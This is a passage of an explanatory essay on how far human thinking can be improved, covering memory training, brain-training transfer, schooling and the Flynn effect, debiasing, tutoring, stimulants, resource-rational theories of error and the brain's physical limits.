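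On the fourth day Faloon told the researchers that he had reached his limit, at eight or nine digits. On the fifth day his span jumped because he had begun to hear the digits as running times. He was a good long-distance runner, so he could remember a group of three or four digits as a single thing he already knew. Chase and Ericsson (1980) explain in *Skilled Memory* that he remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. The digits 896 can't be a running time, so he remembered them as the age of a very old man, 89.6.

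Faloon also needed a way to keep the groups in order. Another volunteer turned digits into dates and times of day but never developed such a system, and she stopped improving at about 18 digits, or four groups, according to Chase and Ericsson's *Skill and Working Memory* (1982). Faloon decided before each trial how he would arrange the groups into clusters, and later arranged the clusters into larger clusters, so he never had to keep more than about four things in order at once. With four digits in a group and four groups in a cluster, four clusters hold 64 digits, and one more level is more than enough for 80.

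To check that the running times mattered, the researchers gave Faloon sequences that he couldn't turn into times. His average span, which had been 16 digits that week, fell below 13. When they gave him sequences made entirely of plausible times, his span rose from about 15 to 19.5.

The skill did not carry over to letters. After three months of practice with digits, Faloon could still remember only about six consonants, because he couldn't turn them into running times. Chess masters have a similar limitation. After looking at a position from a real game for a few seconds, they can reproduce almost all of it, but they do as badly as novices when the pieces are placed at random.

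Other people have made gains similar to Faloon's. A second runner learned his system and reached 68 digits, and *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes two young adults with average memories who learned to recall 80 to 90. A random digit carries 3.3 bits, so Faloon went from storing 23 bits to storing about 266. Training let him go on storing information for longer, but he still took it in at 3.3 bits per second, well within the limit of 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour.

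### Memory training for ordinary people

Memory champions use a more general technique called the method of loci. They imagine walking a familiar route and leaving a picture of each item at a landmark. To recall the items, they imagine walking the route again.

Martin Dresler and colleagues (2017) tested whether other people could learn the method. Of the three groups into which they divided 51 people, one practised the method for half an hour a day over six weeks, one practised a working-memory task, and one did nothing. *You Can Become a Memory Champion, Too* (Graber-Stiehl, 2017) reports that people could remember between 26 and 30 words from a list of 72 beforehand. Afterwards the first group remembered 35 more words, the second 11 more and the third 7 more. Since the third group improved without training, the method was probably responsible for about 28 of the first group's 35 extra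 words. Four months later the first group still remembered 22 more words than at the start.

For comparison, memory champions recalled nearly 71 of the 72 words. But they told the researchers that the skill doesn't help with the rest of their lives. In Goldman (2017), *Memorization tool bulks up brain's internal connections, scientists say*, one of the researchers says they lose their car keys as often as anyone else.

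Studies of training usually report gains in standard deviations, so that results from different tests can be compared. *The method of loci in the context of psychological research* (Ondřej, 2025) pooled experiments on adults and found that the method beat simple repetition by 0.88 standard deviations. This means the average person using the method remembers more than about 81 percent of those who use repetition. Ondřej rates the quality of the evidence as low to very low, mainly because many of the experiments were weakly designed. The effect is large enough that better experiments would probably still find it, though it might be smaller.

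### Brain training and far transfer

Training an ability that people use for everything would be far more useful. Many commercial programmes try to train working memory, the small store that holds what a person is thinking about. In a typical exercise, people watch a stream of items and respond whenever the current one matches the one shown two or three steps earlier. Psychologists call improvement on similar tasks "near transfer" and improvement on very different tasks, such as reasoning or mathematics, "far transfer".

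Several early studies reported far transfer, including higher scores on intelligence tests. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) explains why these reports were unreliable. The typical study had about 20 people per group, too few to reliably detect a gain much smaller than 0.8 or 0.9 standard deviations. That is at least 12 points on an IQ test, which is a lot to expect from a few weeks of computer exercises. Reliably detecting a more plausible gain of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 people per group, and almost no study had that many. The small studies that did find a gain therefore tended to exaggerate it, and journals were more likely to publish them.

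Sala and colleagues combined meta-analyses covering almost 22,000 people. They corrected for unpublished results and counted only studies whose comparison group also did something demanding, since people may try harder on a test when they expect to have improved. With these adjustments, working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.19 standard deviations. Working-memory training, video games, music lessons and chess lessons all had zero effect on tasks unlike those practiced.

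Later reviews support this. In *Can we enhance working memory?*, Rodas, Asimakopoulou and Greene (2024) estimated the effect of working memory training on healthy adults' fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, at 0.007 standard deviations, or about a tenth of an IQ point. In *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed*, Aksayli, Sala and Gobet reviewed 50 studies of Cogmed, a commercial training programme, and found effects near zero on attention, intelligence, language and mathematics.

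Some studies still report exceptions. In *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children*, 29 children got better at exact calculation, but not at estimating, after six training sessions. In *A comparison of single-domain and multidomain executive functions cognitive training*, older adults who practised updating their memory, switching between tasks and resisting distractions got better at remembering to do things at the right time. Both skills depend heavily on what people had practised, so the results may be closer to near transfer than they first appear. The study of children was also about as small as earlier studies that misled researchers.

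### A year of school

Schooling does raise scores on intelligence tests. This is hard to prove because children who score higher also tend to stay in school longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, pooled data on more than 600,000 people from studies that dealt with this problem in one of three ways:

| Comparison | IQ points per extra year of school |
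|---|---|
| People with different amounts of education, allowing for their scores on an earlier test | 1.2 |
| People whom a change in the law did or did not keep in school longer | 2.1 |
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 |

The last figure is the least useful for estimating a lasting gain. The children were about ten years old, and many of the tests covered reading, arithmetic and science, which school teaches directly. On the other tests the gain was 3.8 points. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies of this type that followed the children into adulthood.

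Changes in the law give the best evidence that schooling raises IQ, because pupils didn't choose them. Norway added two years of compulsory schooling in the 1960s, starting at different times in different places, and each extra year raised men's IQ scores at conscription by about 3.7 points. Across all studies of such changes, the gain was no smaller in people tested in old age, but in studies that adjusted for earlier scores, it shrank from about 2.2 points at age 18 to 0.5 at 83.

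Schooling may succeed where brain training fails because there is so much more of it. It also teaches hundreds of separate skills, and an intelligence test samples many of them, so a higher score could come from many specific improvements without any change in general ability. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not settle this, because most of the studies reported results for individual tests. No one knows whether the gains from successive years add up, either. If they did, six extra years at 2.1 points each would be worth nearly 13 points, but later years may well add less than earlier ones.

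### The Flynn effect

IQ scores also rose across whole populations for most of the twentieth century. Average scores don't show this rise because test publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they update a test. The political scientist James Flynn found it in the 1980s by comparing how the same people scored on old and new versions. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek (2015) pooled data on nearly four million people and estimated the rise at about 2.8 points a decade. Scores rose faster on tests of abstract reasoning than on vocabulary and general knowledge tests.

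At that rate, an average person from a century ago would score about 72 on today's scale, close to the level at which psychologists begin to diagnose intellectual disability. Flynn thought that absurd, and argued that people had learned to look at the world differently. Someone in 1900 who was asked what dogs and rabbits have in common might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, but the test gives full marks for saying that both are mammals. People who grow up sorting things into abstract categories do better on such questions, even if they are no better at practical work such as farming.

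Other evidence also suggests that the scores exaggerate the change in ability. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2004) found that the gains did not follow the pattern expected if only the underlying abilities had risen, so people from different generations with the same ability could get different scores. Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier (2013) found that gains tended to be smaller on the tests that best reflect general ability. The gains still have value, because abstract classification is useful in science and many modern jobs.

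Genes almost certainly didn't cause the Flynn effect. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) studied Norwegian conscripts, whose scores rose for decades and then fell among men born after the mid-1970s. Both the rise and the fall also appeared between brothers. But better food and fewer childhood infections may have contributed to the rise, and those alter the brain as it grows. The Flynn effect is therefore evidence of how much a changed environment can do for people with the same genes, which may be more than training can do for an adult.

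### Training in judgement

People could improve their judgement without a higher IQ if they can learn to avoid particular mistakes. Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) had people play a computer game or watch a video about several common biases, including confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. The game made players commit the errors, then gave them feedback and more practice. It reduced bias by at least 32 percent immediately and at least 24 percent two months or more later. The video reduced it by at least 19 percent at both times.

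Trained people might have learned only to recognise the kind of question on the researchers' tests. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) therefore tested whether the training improved a decision that nobody had linked to it. For a course, 290 graduate students had to solve a case in which a racing team must decide whether to compete on a cold day after a series of engine failures. The case disguises the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Students who also look at the races without failures can see that cold makes failure more likely. Some students happened to be trained before they did the case and others after it. Those trained first were 29 percent less likely to choose the poor solution that confirmed their first idea.

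This is better evidence of transfer than anything from brain training, although the timetable determined who had the training first, and the students made only one decision. The training taught students to look for evidence against their own ideas, a rule that applies to many subjects, whereas Faloon's use of running times could help only with digits.

Forecasting tournaments give a longer record. From 2011 to 2015 an American intelligence agency paid for contests in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of political events, such as whether a leader would lose office by a given date. Researchers graded them with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is

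(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to different conditions in the first two years and found that training in probability and working in teams each improved accuracy. The most accurate forecasters improved further when the researchers grouped them together. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) followed the training over all four years. It took less than an hour and taught people, among other things, to start from how often similar events have happened and to average several estimates. In each year, it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent compared with no training.

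Improving a score by 10 percent, from 0.20 to 0.18 for example, is like giving a 58 percent chance instead of 55 to something that then happens. No forecaster could reach a perfect score of zero, because some of the events were unpredictable, so the training closed more than 10 percent of the gap between the forecasters' scores and the best possible one. That is a good result for an hour of training, and the improvement lasted through tournaments of several months. Practice also helped. Forecasters find out whether they were right, which many professionals seldom do.

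### Tutoring

In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom made the best-known claim about how much better students could do. He reported that the average student with a personal tutor did better than 98 percent of students in an ordinary class, a gain of two standard deviations. He challenged researchers to find a way of teaching whole classes that worked as well.

The evidence on tutoring was thin and came mainly from experiments by two doctoral students. Children studied probability or map-reading for about three weeks, then took a test on exactly that material. The tutored children also took extra quizzes and had to correct their mistakes before moving on, so the tutor wasn't the only difference between the groups.

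Later estimates are much lower than Bloom's. Kurt VanLehn (2011) found an average gain of 0.79 standard deviations from human tutors and 0.76 from computer tutors that respond to each step of a student's work. Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan (2020) pooled 96 randomised trials of school tutoring and found an average gain of 0.37, which would put the average tutored student ahead of about 64 percent of untutored students. Matthew Kraft, Beth Schueler and Grace Falken (2024) found that large programmes had a third to a half the effect of small ones. Tutoring still works well by the standards of education research, but Bloom's figure is a poor guide to what an ordinary school could achieve.

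Some studies of AI tutors have again reported large gains. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) tested one on 194 physics students at Harvard. One week, half the students used the tutor at home while the others attended a class built around problems and discussion, and the next week they swapped. Students learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time. As in Bloom's studies, though, the test came immediately after a short lesson and covered only that lesson.

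In Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) evaluated six weeks of after-school sessions in which pupils worked with a chatbot while a teacher supervised. The pupils' English improved by 0.23 standard deviations. The comparison group had no extra sessions, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time and the teacher.

A trial in Britain by Google and the education company Eedi (2025) compared human tutors working alone with an AI tutor whose messages a person checked before students saw them. Students with the AI tutor solved 66 percent of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 61 percent for students with human tutors. The trial had only 165 students.

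Better practice scores with a chatbot can also hide a failure to learn. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Students who used an ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher on practice problems than students without one, but 17 percent lower on an exam taken without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers scored 127 percent higher on practice problems and about the same on the exam as students who had never had one. These trials used models much weaker than the ones available at the end of 2026, so they don't show how well a current model could teach.

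### What professional Go players learned from machines

Professional Go players were as likely as anyone to have reached the limit of what training can do, but they began to play better soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. The quality of their play had hardly changed for decades before that. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) found this by examining 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. For each move, they used a Go program to compare the player's chance of winning with the chance after the program's own choice.

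Players could have improved by memorising the program's usual moves. Copying those moves would raise their scores automatically, because a similar program graded their play. A separate study by Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that the improvement was greatest early in the game, when memorised sequences are most useful.

But copying doesn't seem to explain all of it. Shin and colleagues found that players more often departed from sequences seen in earlier games, and that these new moves had become better. According to the writer Henrik Karlsson's account of the research, about 40 percent of the improvement came from moves that players could have memorised from a program, and the other 60 percent came from moves the program would not have chosen. Players had apparently learned something about why the program's moves worked.

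The players' long plateau before 2016 was therefore due to the lack of a better source of feedback, not to the limits of their brains. A program can evaluate any move within seconds, including moves that no human teacher would have thought worth discussing.

### Stimulants

Some healthy people take prescription stimulants hoping to think better. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) tested three of these drugs, methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), dexamphetamine and modafinil, on 40 adults. Each person took each drug and a placebo on different days, and neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

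The participants then solved problems in which they had to find the most valuable selection from a set of items, each with a weight and a value, without exceeding a weight limit. Twelve items allow 4,096 selections, which is too many to try them all, so people have to search well. On the drugs, people spent longer and tried more moves, but each move improved their solution less, and they were no more likely to find the best selection. People who were above average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs.

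Simpler tasks give slightly better results. Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled trials in healthy adults and found an average improvement of 0.21 standard deviations from methylphenidate and 0.12 from modafinil, but no clear overall benefit from dexamphetamine. In a chess experiment by Andreas Franke and colleagues (2017), players on methylphenidate or modafinil thought longer about their moves and lost more games by running out of time. They did better than on a placebo only when the researchers adjusted for the time they had used. Stimulants seem to increase people's effort more than the quality of their work. That may help a tired person with a dull task, but it does little for someone using the wrong approach.

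### Doing part of the work outside the head

Tools can improve performance without changing what a person can do alone. To multiply one four-digit number by another, a person has to multiply 16 pairs of digits, keep the results in the right columns and add them up. Doing this mentally requires keeping track of far more than the handful of items people can hold in mind at once. It is easy with written numerals, because the person can write down each result and work on one pair of digits at a time. Expert mental calculators overcome the same limit by spending years memorising facts about numbers.

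The right notation can also make evidence easier to use. In experiments by Legge and colleagues, observers comparing averages at a glance were nearly four times as efficient with dots on a graph as with printed numbers.

Checklists help with a different weakness, forgetting steps one already knows. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item surgical checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Teams used it to confirm things like the patient's identity and whether they had given antibiotics. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of patients, and complications fell from 11 to 7 percent. But the study compared the same hospitals before and after, so other improvements may have contributed. When David Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 Ontario hospitals that had adopted such checklists, deaths had fallen only from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, which could have been chance. The Ontario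 hospitals may have had less to gain, and some teams may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks.

Formulas also improve judgement by taking over the weighing of cues. Experts weigh cues hardly more consistently than other people do, but anyone who works out a weighted sum on a calculator gets the same answer every time.

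## Whether human errors are the best a limited brain can do

The main argument that people have little room to improve is based on the effort of thinking. Weighing cues without a calculator, like any thinking, takes time and attention that could go to something else, so beyond some point a more accurate answer isn't worth the effort. If people usually stop near that point, many of the errors in the sections above are sensible, because avoiding them would leave people worse off overall.

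### The value of an answer minus the cost of finding it

Lieder and Griffiths turn this idea into a definition. Of all the procedures a brain can carry out, the resource-rational one has the highest value of

expected benefit of the result − expected cost of the thinking

Making a decision takes time and mental effort that a person could have spent on something else, and the value of what they gave up has to be subtracted from the value of the result. Suppose someone can choose a restaurant in one minute by comparing prices and get a meal worth 20 points on average, or spend half an hour reading reviews and get one worth 25. If a minute spent elsewhere is worth half a point, comparing prices nets 19.5 points and reading reviews nets 10. If a minute is worth only a tenth of a point, comparing prices nets 19.9 and reading reviews nets 22. Someone who sees only the meals therefore can't tell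 whether comparing prices was a mistake, because that depends on what the person's time was worth.

People don't have to do this calculation before every decision, and doing so would use up the time they were trying to save. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution and learning have usually found a good procedure already. They report that participants in planning experiments achieved about 86 percent of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time spent, so a perfect strategy would have improved their results by only about a sixth. Participants followed the optimal strategy only about 55 percent of the time, so their other choices must have been nearly as good. But researchers have mostly applied the theory to simple laboratory tasks whose structure they know completely.

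The theory has also made a successful prediction. A computer searched for the best way to choose among several bets when people have to click on each payoff to see it. When the stakes were small and one outcome was much more likely than the others, the best strategy was to look only at the payoffs for that outcome and take the first bet that paid enough. Nobody had described this strategy before, and a later experiment found that people use it under those conditions.

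Some errors in belief revision may have a similar origin. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) cites work by Zhu and Griffiths (2026) in which limited computation can make a person respond only partly to new evidence, as in conservatism. Lieder and Griffiths cite a model by the economist Xavier Gabaix that predicts base-rate neglect.

### Deciding from one mental sample

An ideal observer weighs every possibility. It takes less computation to imagine a few possibilities, with more likely ones coming to mind more often, and choose the answer that most of them support. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) calculated how many of these mental samples a person should take.

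Suppose a driver can reach the airport by a bridge or a tunnel, and the driver's evidence gives the tunnel a 70 percent chance of being faster. An ideal observer always takes the tunnel and is right 70 percent of the time. A driver who imagines the traffic once, and takes whichever route comes out faster, picks the tunnel 70 percent of the time and so is right with probability (0.7 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.3), or 58 percent.

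Most of the benefit comes from the first sample. If decisions range evenly from toss-ups to certainties, the formula used by Vul and colleagues gives an average accuracy of 67 percent with one sample, 70 percent with three and 75 percent for the ideal observer. Now suppose that acting on a decision takes one second, each sample takes a fifth of a second, and a right answer earns a point while a wrong one loses a point. In ten minutes a person could then earn:

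| Samples per decision | Decisions made | Accuracy | Net points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 67% | 167 |
| 3 | 375 | 70% | 150 |
| 99 | 29 | 75% | 14 |

Thinking less about each decision can earn a person more points, because it leaves time for more decisions. But if a sample took only a twentieth of a second, a person would earn 209 points by taking three samples per decision and 190 by taking one. Vul and colleagues found that one sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. If wrong answers carry no penalty and acting takes less than twice as long as sampling, guessing at random is best.

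People's answers often look like single samples. In Griffiths and Tenenbaum's experiment on everyday predictions, individual answers varied about as much as the quantities themselves, as if each person had thought of one cake and reported how long it took to bake. Vul and colleagues also describe an experiment in which more than 100 people learned to sort objects into two categories. As a group they seemed to average over all the plausible rules, but most individuals seemed to use just one or a few.

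This defence of quick, inconsistent choices is good but limited. It assumes that the samples come from the right distribution, which means the person has already weighed the evidence correctly. Extra samples wouldn't help someone who gives the evidence a third of its proper weight or has never thought of the right explanation. The calculation also assumes that another decision of equal value is always waiting. A surgeon deciding whether to operate has no reason to accept a 67 percent chance of being right when a few more seconds of thought would raise it to 70. People seem to allow for this to some extent. Lieder and Griffiths cite experiments in which people chose the likelier option more consistently when the pay was higher.

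### Anchoring as a decision to stop early

In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number the wheel showed. The participants then estimated the percentage. Their median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. Psychologists call this anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the number in front of them and adjust it too little.

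*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) argues that it can make sense to stop adjusting an estimate before it reaches the right answer, because each adjustment takes time and later ones improve the estimate less. Suppose a person starts from an anchor 40 points from the right answer and halves the error with each adjustment. The person loses $1 for every point of error, and each adjustment takes $3 worth of time. The first three adjustments remove 20, 10 and 5 points of error, so they are worth making. A fourth would remove only 2.5, so the person should stop with the estimate still 5 points too close to the anchor. If each adjustment took $6 worth of time, the person should stop 10 points short. If adjustments still took $3 worth of time but each point of error lost the person $2, the fourth adjustment would be worth making.

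In a companion paper, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested these predictions in two experiments that penalized people for taking time and for making errors. People adjusted less when the penalty for time was high and more when the penalty for errors was high, whether they had come up with the starting number themselves or received it from the researchers. The theory also fits earlier findings that people adjust less under time pressure, when they have something else to keep in mind, and when they have been drinking.

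Other results fit this account less well. Paying people for accuracy has usually failed to reduce the influence of researcher-supplied numbers on their estimates. Joseph Simmons and colleagues (2010) proposed that this is because payment helps only when people know whether to adjust up or down from the number.

Starting from an irrelevant number is harder to defend than stopping the adjustment early. Lieder and colleagues point out that in ordinary conversation, a number in a question is often a clue to the answer. But a wheel of fortune gives no clue, and neither do people's own social security numbers, which have also worked as anchors. Someone who ignored the wheel and started from the first relevant number that came to mind could make the same few adjustments and would usually end up closer, so starting from the wheel's number saves little or no effort.

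### Habits and limited bits

People also save effort by treating different situations alike. A doctor could tailor every prescription to the patient, but would then have to learn more about each patient and remember more rules. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024) found that people accept smaller rewards in exchange for simpler rules, and that this biases them towards the actions they take most often.

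The complexity of a rule, in bits, is how much a person's actions depend on the situation. Someone who presses a different key for each of four equally common pictures uses 2 bits per choice. Someone who always presses the same key uses none. When a person has only so many bits to spend, the rule that earns the most is

probability of an action ∝ (how often the person takes it overall) × e^(β × expected reward)

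where β grows with the number of bits available. With very few bits, β is near zero, and the person mostly repeats whatever they usually do.

Suppose a doctor prescribes treatment A to 80 percent of patients and treatment B to 20 percent, and B would help a particular patient by one unit more than A. With a β of 1, the weights are 0.8 for A and 0.2 × 2.72, or 0.54, for B, so the patient has only a 40 percent chance of getting B. With a β of 3, the chance rises to 83 percent. No other rule that used as few bits as the lower-β doctor's would do better on average, even though that doctor seems to prescribe out of habit.

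In *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) tested whether people adjust how many bits they use to suit the task. In one experiment, 97 people learned which of four keys went with each of four pictures. The right key was rewarded 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. Each round lasted about three minutes, so people who responded faster got more turns.

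A longer pause between turns makes careful choices more worthwhile. Suppose finding the right key takes 0.9 seconds and is rewarded 75 percent of the time, while pressing the same key every turn takes 0.4 seconds and is rewarded 37.5 percent of the time. With no pause, the careful player earns 0.83 rewards a second and the careless one 0.94. With a two-second pause, the careful player earns 0.26 and the careless one 0.16. People used more bits when the pauses were longer. In other experiments, they used more bits when there were more pictures to tell apart and when the rewards were larger. They also earned close to the maximum for the number of bits they used.

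Participants generally used too few bits of information to maximise their earnings, even after the researchers allowed for the time that careful choices take. Liu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to mental effort. This counts as an explanation only if someone can measure the effort separately.

### Why brains aren't bigger or faster

If errors come from limited resources, why didn't natural selection provide more resources? In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig answer that improving one ability often worsens another. A driver has to concentrate, but one who concentrates too hard on a single thing can miss a pedestrian. A very detailed memory can make it harder to see what different experiences have in common. Hills and Hertwig therefore argue that many traits work best at a moderate level, and that drugs which help people below that level may harm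 people who are already there. The stimulant trial described earlier fits this view, since the drugs tended to hurt the better performers.

Brains also use a lot of energy. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports that the human brain makes up 2 percent of the body's weight but uses 20 percent of its energy at rest. In newborns, the brain uses 65 percent. Gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees have between 20 and 40 billion neurons and may spend up to eight hours a day finding food. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel believes that people could support 86 billion neurons only because their ancestors learned to cook, which lets people get many more calories from the same food.

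Much of this energy goes on communication, which accounts for about four fifths of energy use in the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. Signals travel from cell to cell along fibres called axons, and a bigger brain needs longer ones. Doubling the width of an axon doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40 percent faster. Yet cutting back on wiring also has a drawback. In a study of 29 people, Edward Bullmore's team found that those with the fastest and most direct connections between brain areas had the best working memory.

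Smaller neurons could be packed closer together, but they would be unreliable. An axon sends a signal when tiny protein valves in its wall open, and heat can open a valve at random. A large axon has so many valves that one opening at random makes no difference. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin calculated that at a width of 150 to 200 nanometres, a single valve can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably already send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than a hundred. Laughlin still doubts that brains face a hard limit and expects diminishing returns, according to an earlier version of Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*.

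These are physical measurements, so nobody can accuse the researchers of choosing them to fit people's mistakes. But they explain why human brains aren't larger or faster, and gains in size or speed don't count as headroom. A brain might have close to the best possible neurons and still use a poor method for multiplying numbers or weighing evidence.

Energy also limits what a brain of fixed size can do. Lieder and Griffiths cite an estimate that only about 1 percent of the brain's neurons can be highly active at once. A better method would have to work within that limit, so a comparison that counts every neuron as available would overstate how much better the brain could do.

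### When evolution leaves room for improvement

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg propose testing any supposed improvement to human beings by asking why, if it would be so good, it hasn't already evolved. They think anyone who can't answer should suspect a hidden drawback. They accept three kinds of answer.

Conditions may have changed since the brain evolved. Food was once scarce, but many people today could easily supply a brain that used 10 percent more energy. An adult who burns 1,500 calories a day at rest spends about 300 of them on the brain, so the increase would be 30 calories, or about a third of a banana. The tasks have changed too. People did not evolve to read medical scans or judge loan applications.

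People may also want something that natural selection doesn't favour, such as true beliefs about distant galaxies, which do little to help genes spread. Lieder and Griffiths make a similar point about their own theory. They expect the mind to save effort, even at the expense of accuracy, where beliefs have little effect on the decisions that matter for survival or reward, as in astronomy and philosophy. So even if people were perfectly resource-rational by the standards of their ancestors' lives, they might still have a lot of room to improve at science.

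Finally, evolution may be unable to reach some designs, because the organism has to survive at every intermediate step. In the vertebrate eye, for example, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they pass through the retina. In the octopus eye, the fibres run behind these cells, so there is no blind spot. Vertebrates have kept the worse arrangement for hundreds of millions of years because no series of small improvements leads from it to the better one.

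However, the biologist Gerhard Roth told Scientific American that honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals have the same basic arrangement of circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events. When such different animals arrive at the same arrangement, it is probably a good one. But all of these animals have faced those tasks for a very long time, so their success is little evidence of how well brains handle statistics or chess.

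The test is hardest to pass for drugs that simply increase attention, since small genetic changes could presumably have had the same effect. Training passes much more easily, because natural selection acts on genes and could not have taught people to write down their arithmetic.

### Measuring the cost of thinking

A theory that weighs the benefits of thinking against the resources it uses can explain almost any mistake if researchers may choose how to count those resources after seeing the mistake. Rahnev and Denison made this objection to claims about perception, as described earlier. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs raised a similar one in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths. They noted that the theory attributes errors to decision time in one area, memory in another and communication effort in a third, and warned that this could lead to "just-so" stories. They prefer to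 use the same limit, an information capacity measured in bits, for every task.

Lieder and Griffiths accept much of this. They say researchers should ideally measure people's limits separately, but often estimate them from the behaviour they are trying to explain. When that happens, they want researchers to judge the theory by how well it predicts other behaviour.

Liu and colleagues estimated the cost in time from how long people took to respond, but they had to infer the mental cost from the gap between what people did and what would have paid best. The best fit was a cost that rises faster than the number of bits, so each extra bit is harder than the last. They had registered their predictions about behaviour in advance, but had not planned this analysis.

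One of their four experiments also needed an extra assumption. In it, a right answer usually earned 2.5 cents in one round and 0.025 cents in another, while a wrong answer always earned 0.024 cents. A person who cared only about money would have made no effort in the poorly paid round, because perfect play over 100 turns earned less than a cent more than pressing keys at random, but people made an effort anyway. To fit the results, the researchers assumed that people valued a right answer in that round at 75 percent of its value in the well-paid one. People may well enjoy being right, but the theory is very hard to refute if researchers can adjust both the value of a right answer and the penalty for effort.

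AI models may offer an outside measure of how much thinking a problem takes. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can compare its length with the time people need. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda and colleagues, 2025) reported a close match and drew several critical replies. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that the match stayed almost the same when two models had larger or smaller reasoning budgets, but called length a coarse measure of computation. Even if length measured the work a problem takes, it wouldn't show how much a person would give up to avoid that work, which the argument for small headroom depends on.

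*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) proposes an experiment in which researchers would give an AI model the same problem with different reasoning budgets, chosen at random, and measure how much its chance of success improved. A similar experiment could give people different amounts of time. If extra minutes made little difference, giving up early would be sensible, and the paper notes that people may fail quickly because they judge that more work has little value. If the extra minutes helped a lot, researchers would still need to know what else people could have done with them to judge whether giving up early was a mistake.

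### Errors that more effort would not fix

Some errors are hard to explain as the best a limited brain can do, whatever penalty we assume for effort. For example, people tend to spend too long on each decision when faster decisions would earn more. A dislike of effort can't explain this, though a wish to be right might. Liu and colleagues found that people put in too little effort in their own task, so a single fitted penalty for effort can't account for both errors.

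Training is a more serious problem for the argument. Less than an hour of instruction improved forecasters' scores for months, and Ebbinghaus needed fewer repetitions to memorize a list when he spread them over three days. If people can get better results with the same effort or less, they weren't using the best procedure their brains could carry out. Ignoring a cue isn't always a mistake, though, because simple rules sometimes predict better than complicated ones.

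Lieder and Griffiths answer with a looser definition, which requires only that a procedure be the best one given what a person has learned and what their ancestors' experience has built in. Under this definition, a student who crams may be resource-rational if nobody has told them about spacing their study, even though one sentence of advice could let them learn the same material with about half the repetitions. The definition is easier to defend because it allows for ignorance, but this concedes a great deal, since teaching can reduce ignorance.

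Lieder and Griffiths similarly conclude that training should teach people simple strategies that make the best use of limited time and memory, rather than teach them the laws of probability and hope they apply them. They have begun using computers to find such strategies. They warn that a strategy has to suit the person using it, since one designed for someone who can hold seven items in mind could be disastrous for someone who can hold only four.

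## How much better a mind could run on the same amount of computation

Some strategies are designed for someone who can hold only four items in mind. A mind organised differently might not have that limit, even if it did no more computation than a brain does. To estimate how much better such a mind could be, we need to know roughly how much computation a brain does. In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) thought that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second would probably be enough to match a brain, and that anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ was plausible.

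Brains clearly waste computation on some tasks. In the minute a person might take to multiply two four-digit numbers in their head, a brain could do 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, but the multiplication needs only a few dozen. People mostly use their brains to see, move and talk, though, and nobody knows how few operations those tasks could take. The evidence is indirect and comes from comparing people with each other and with apes, and from measuring how much programs improve on the same hardware.

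### Brain size and test scores

People with bigger brains do slightly better on tests, but they should do much better if ability depended mainly on the amount of computation. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2022) pooled 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Most reasonable ways of combining the studies gave a figure in the mid-0.20s. Gilles Gignac and Timothy Bates (2017) had estimated it at about 0.4 for studies that used the best tests, and Gideon Nave and colleagues (2019) found 0.19 among about 13,600 British volunteers who took a short reasoning test.

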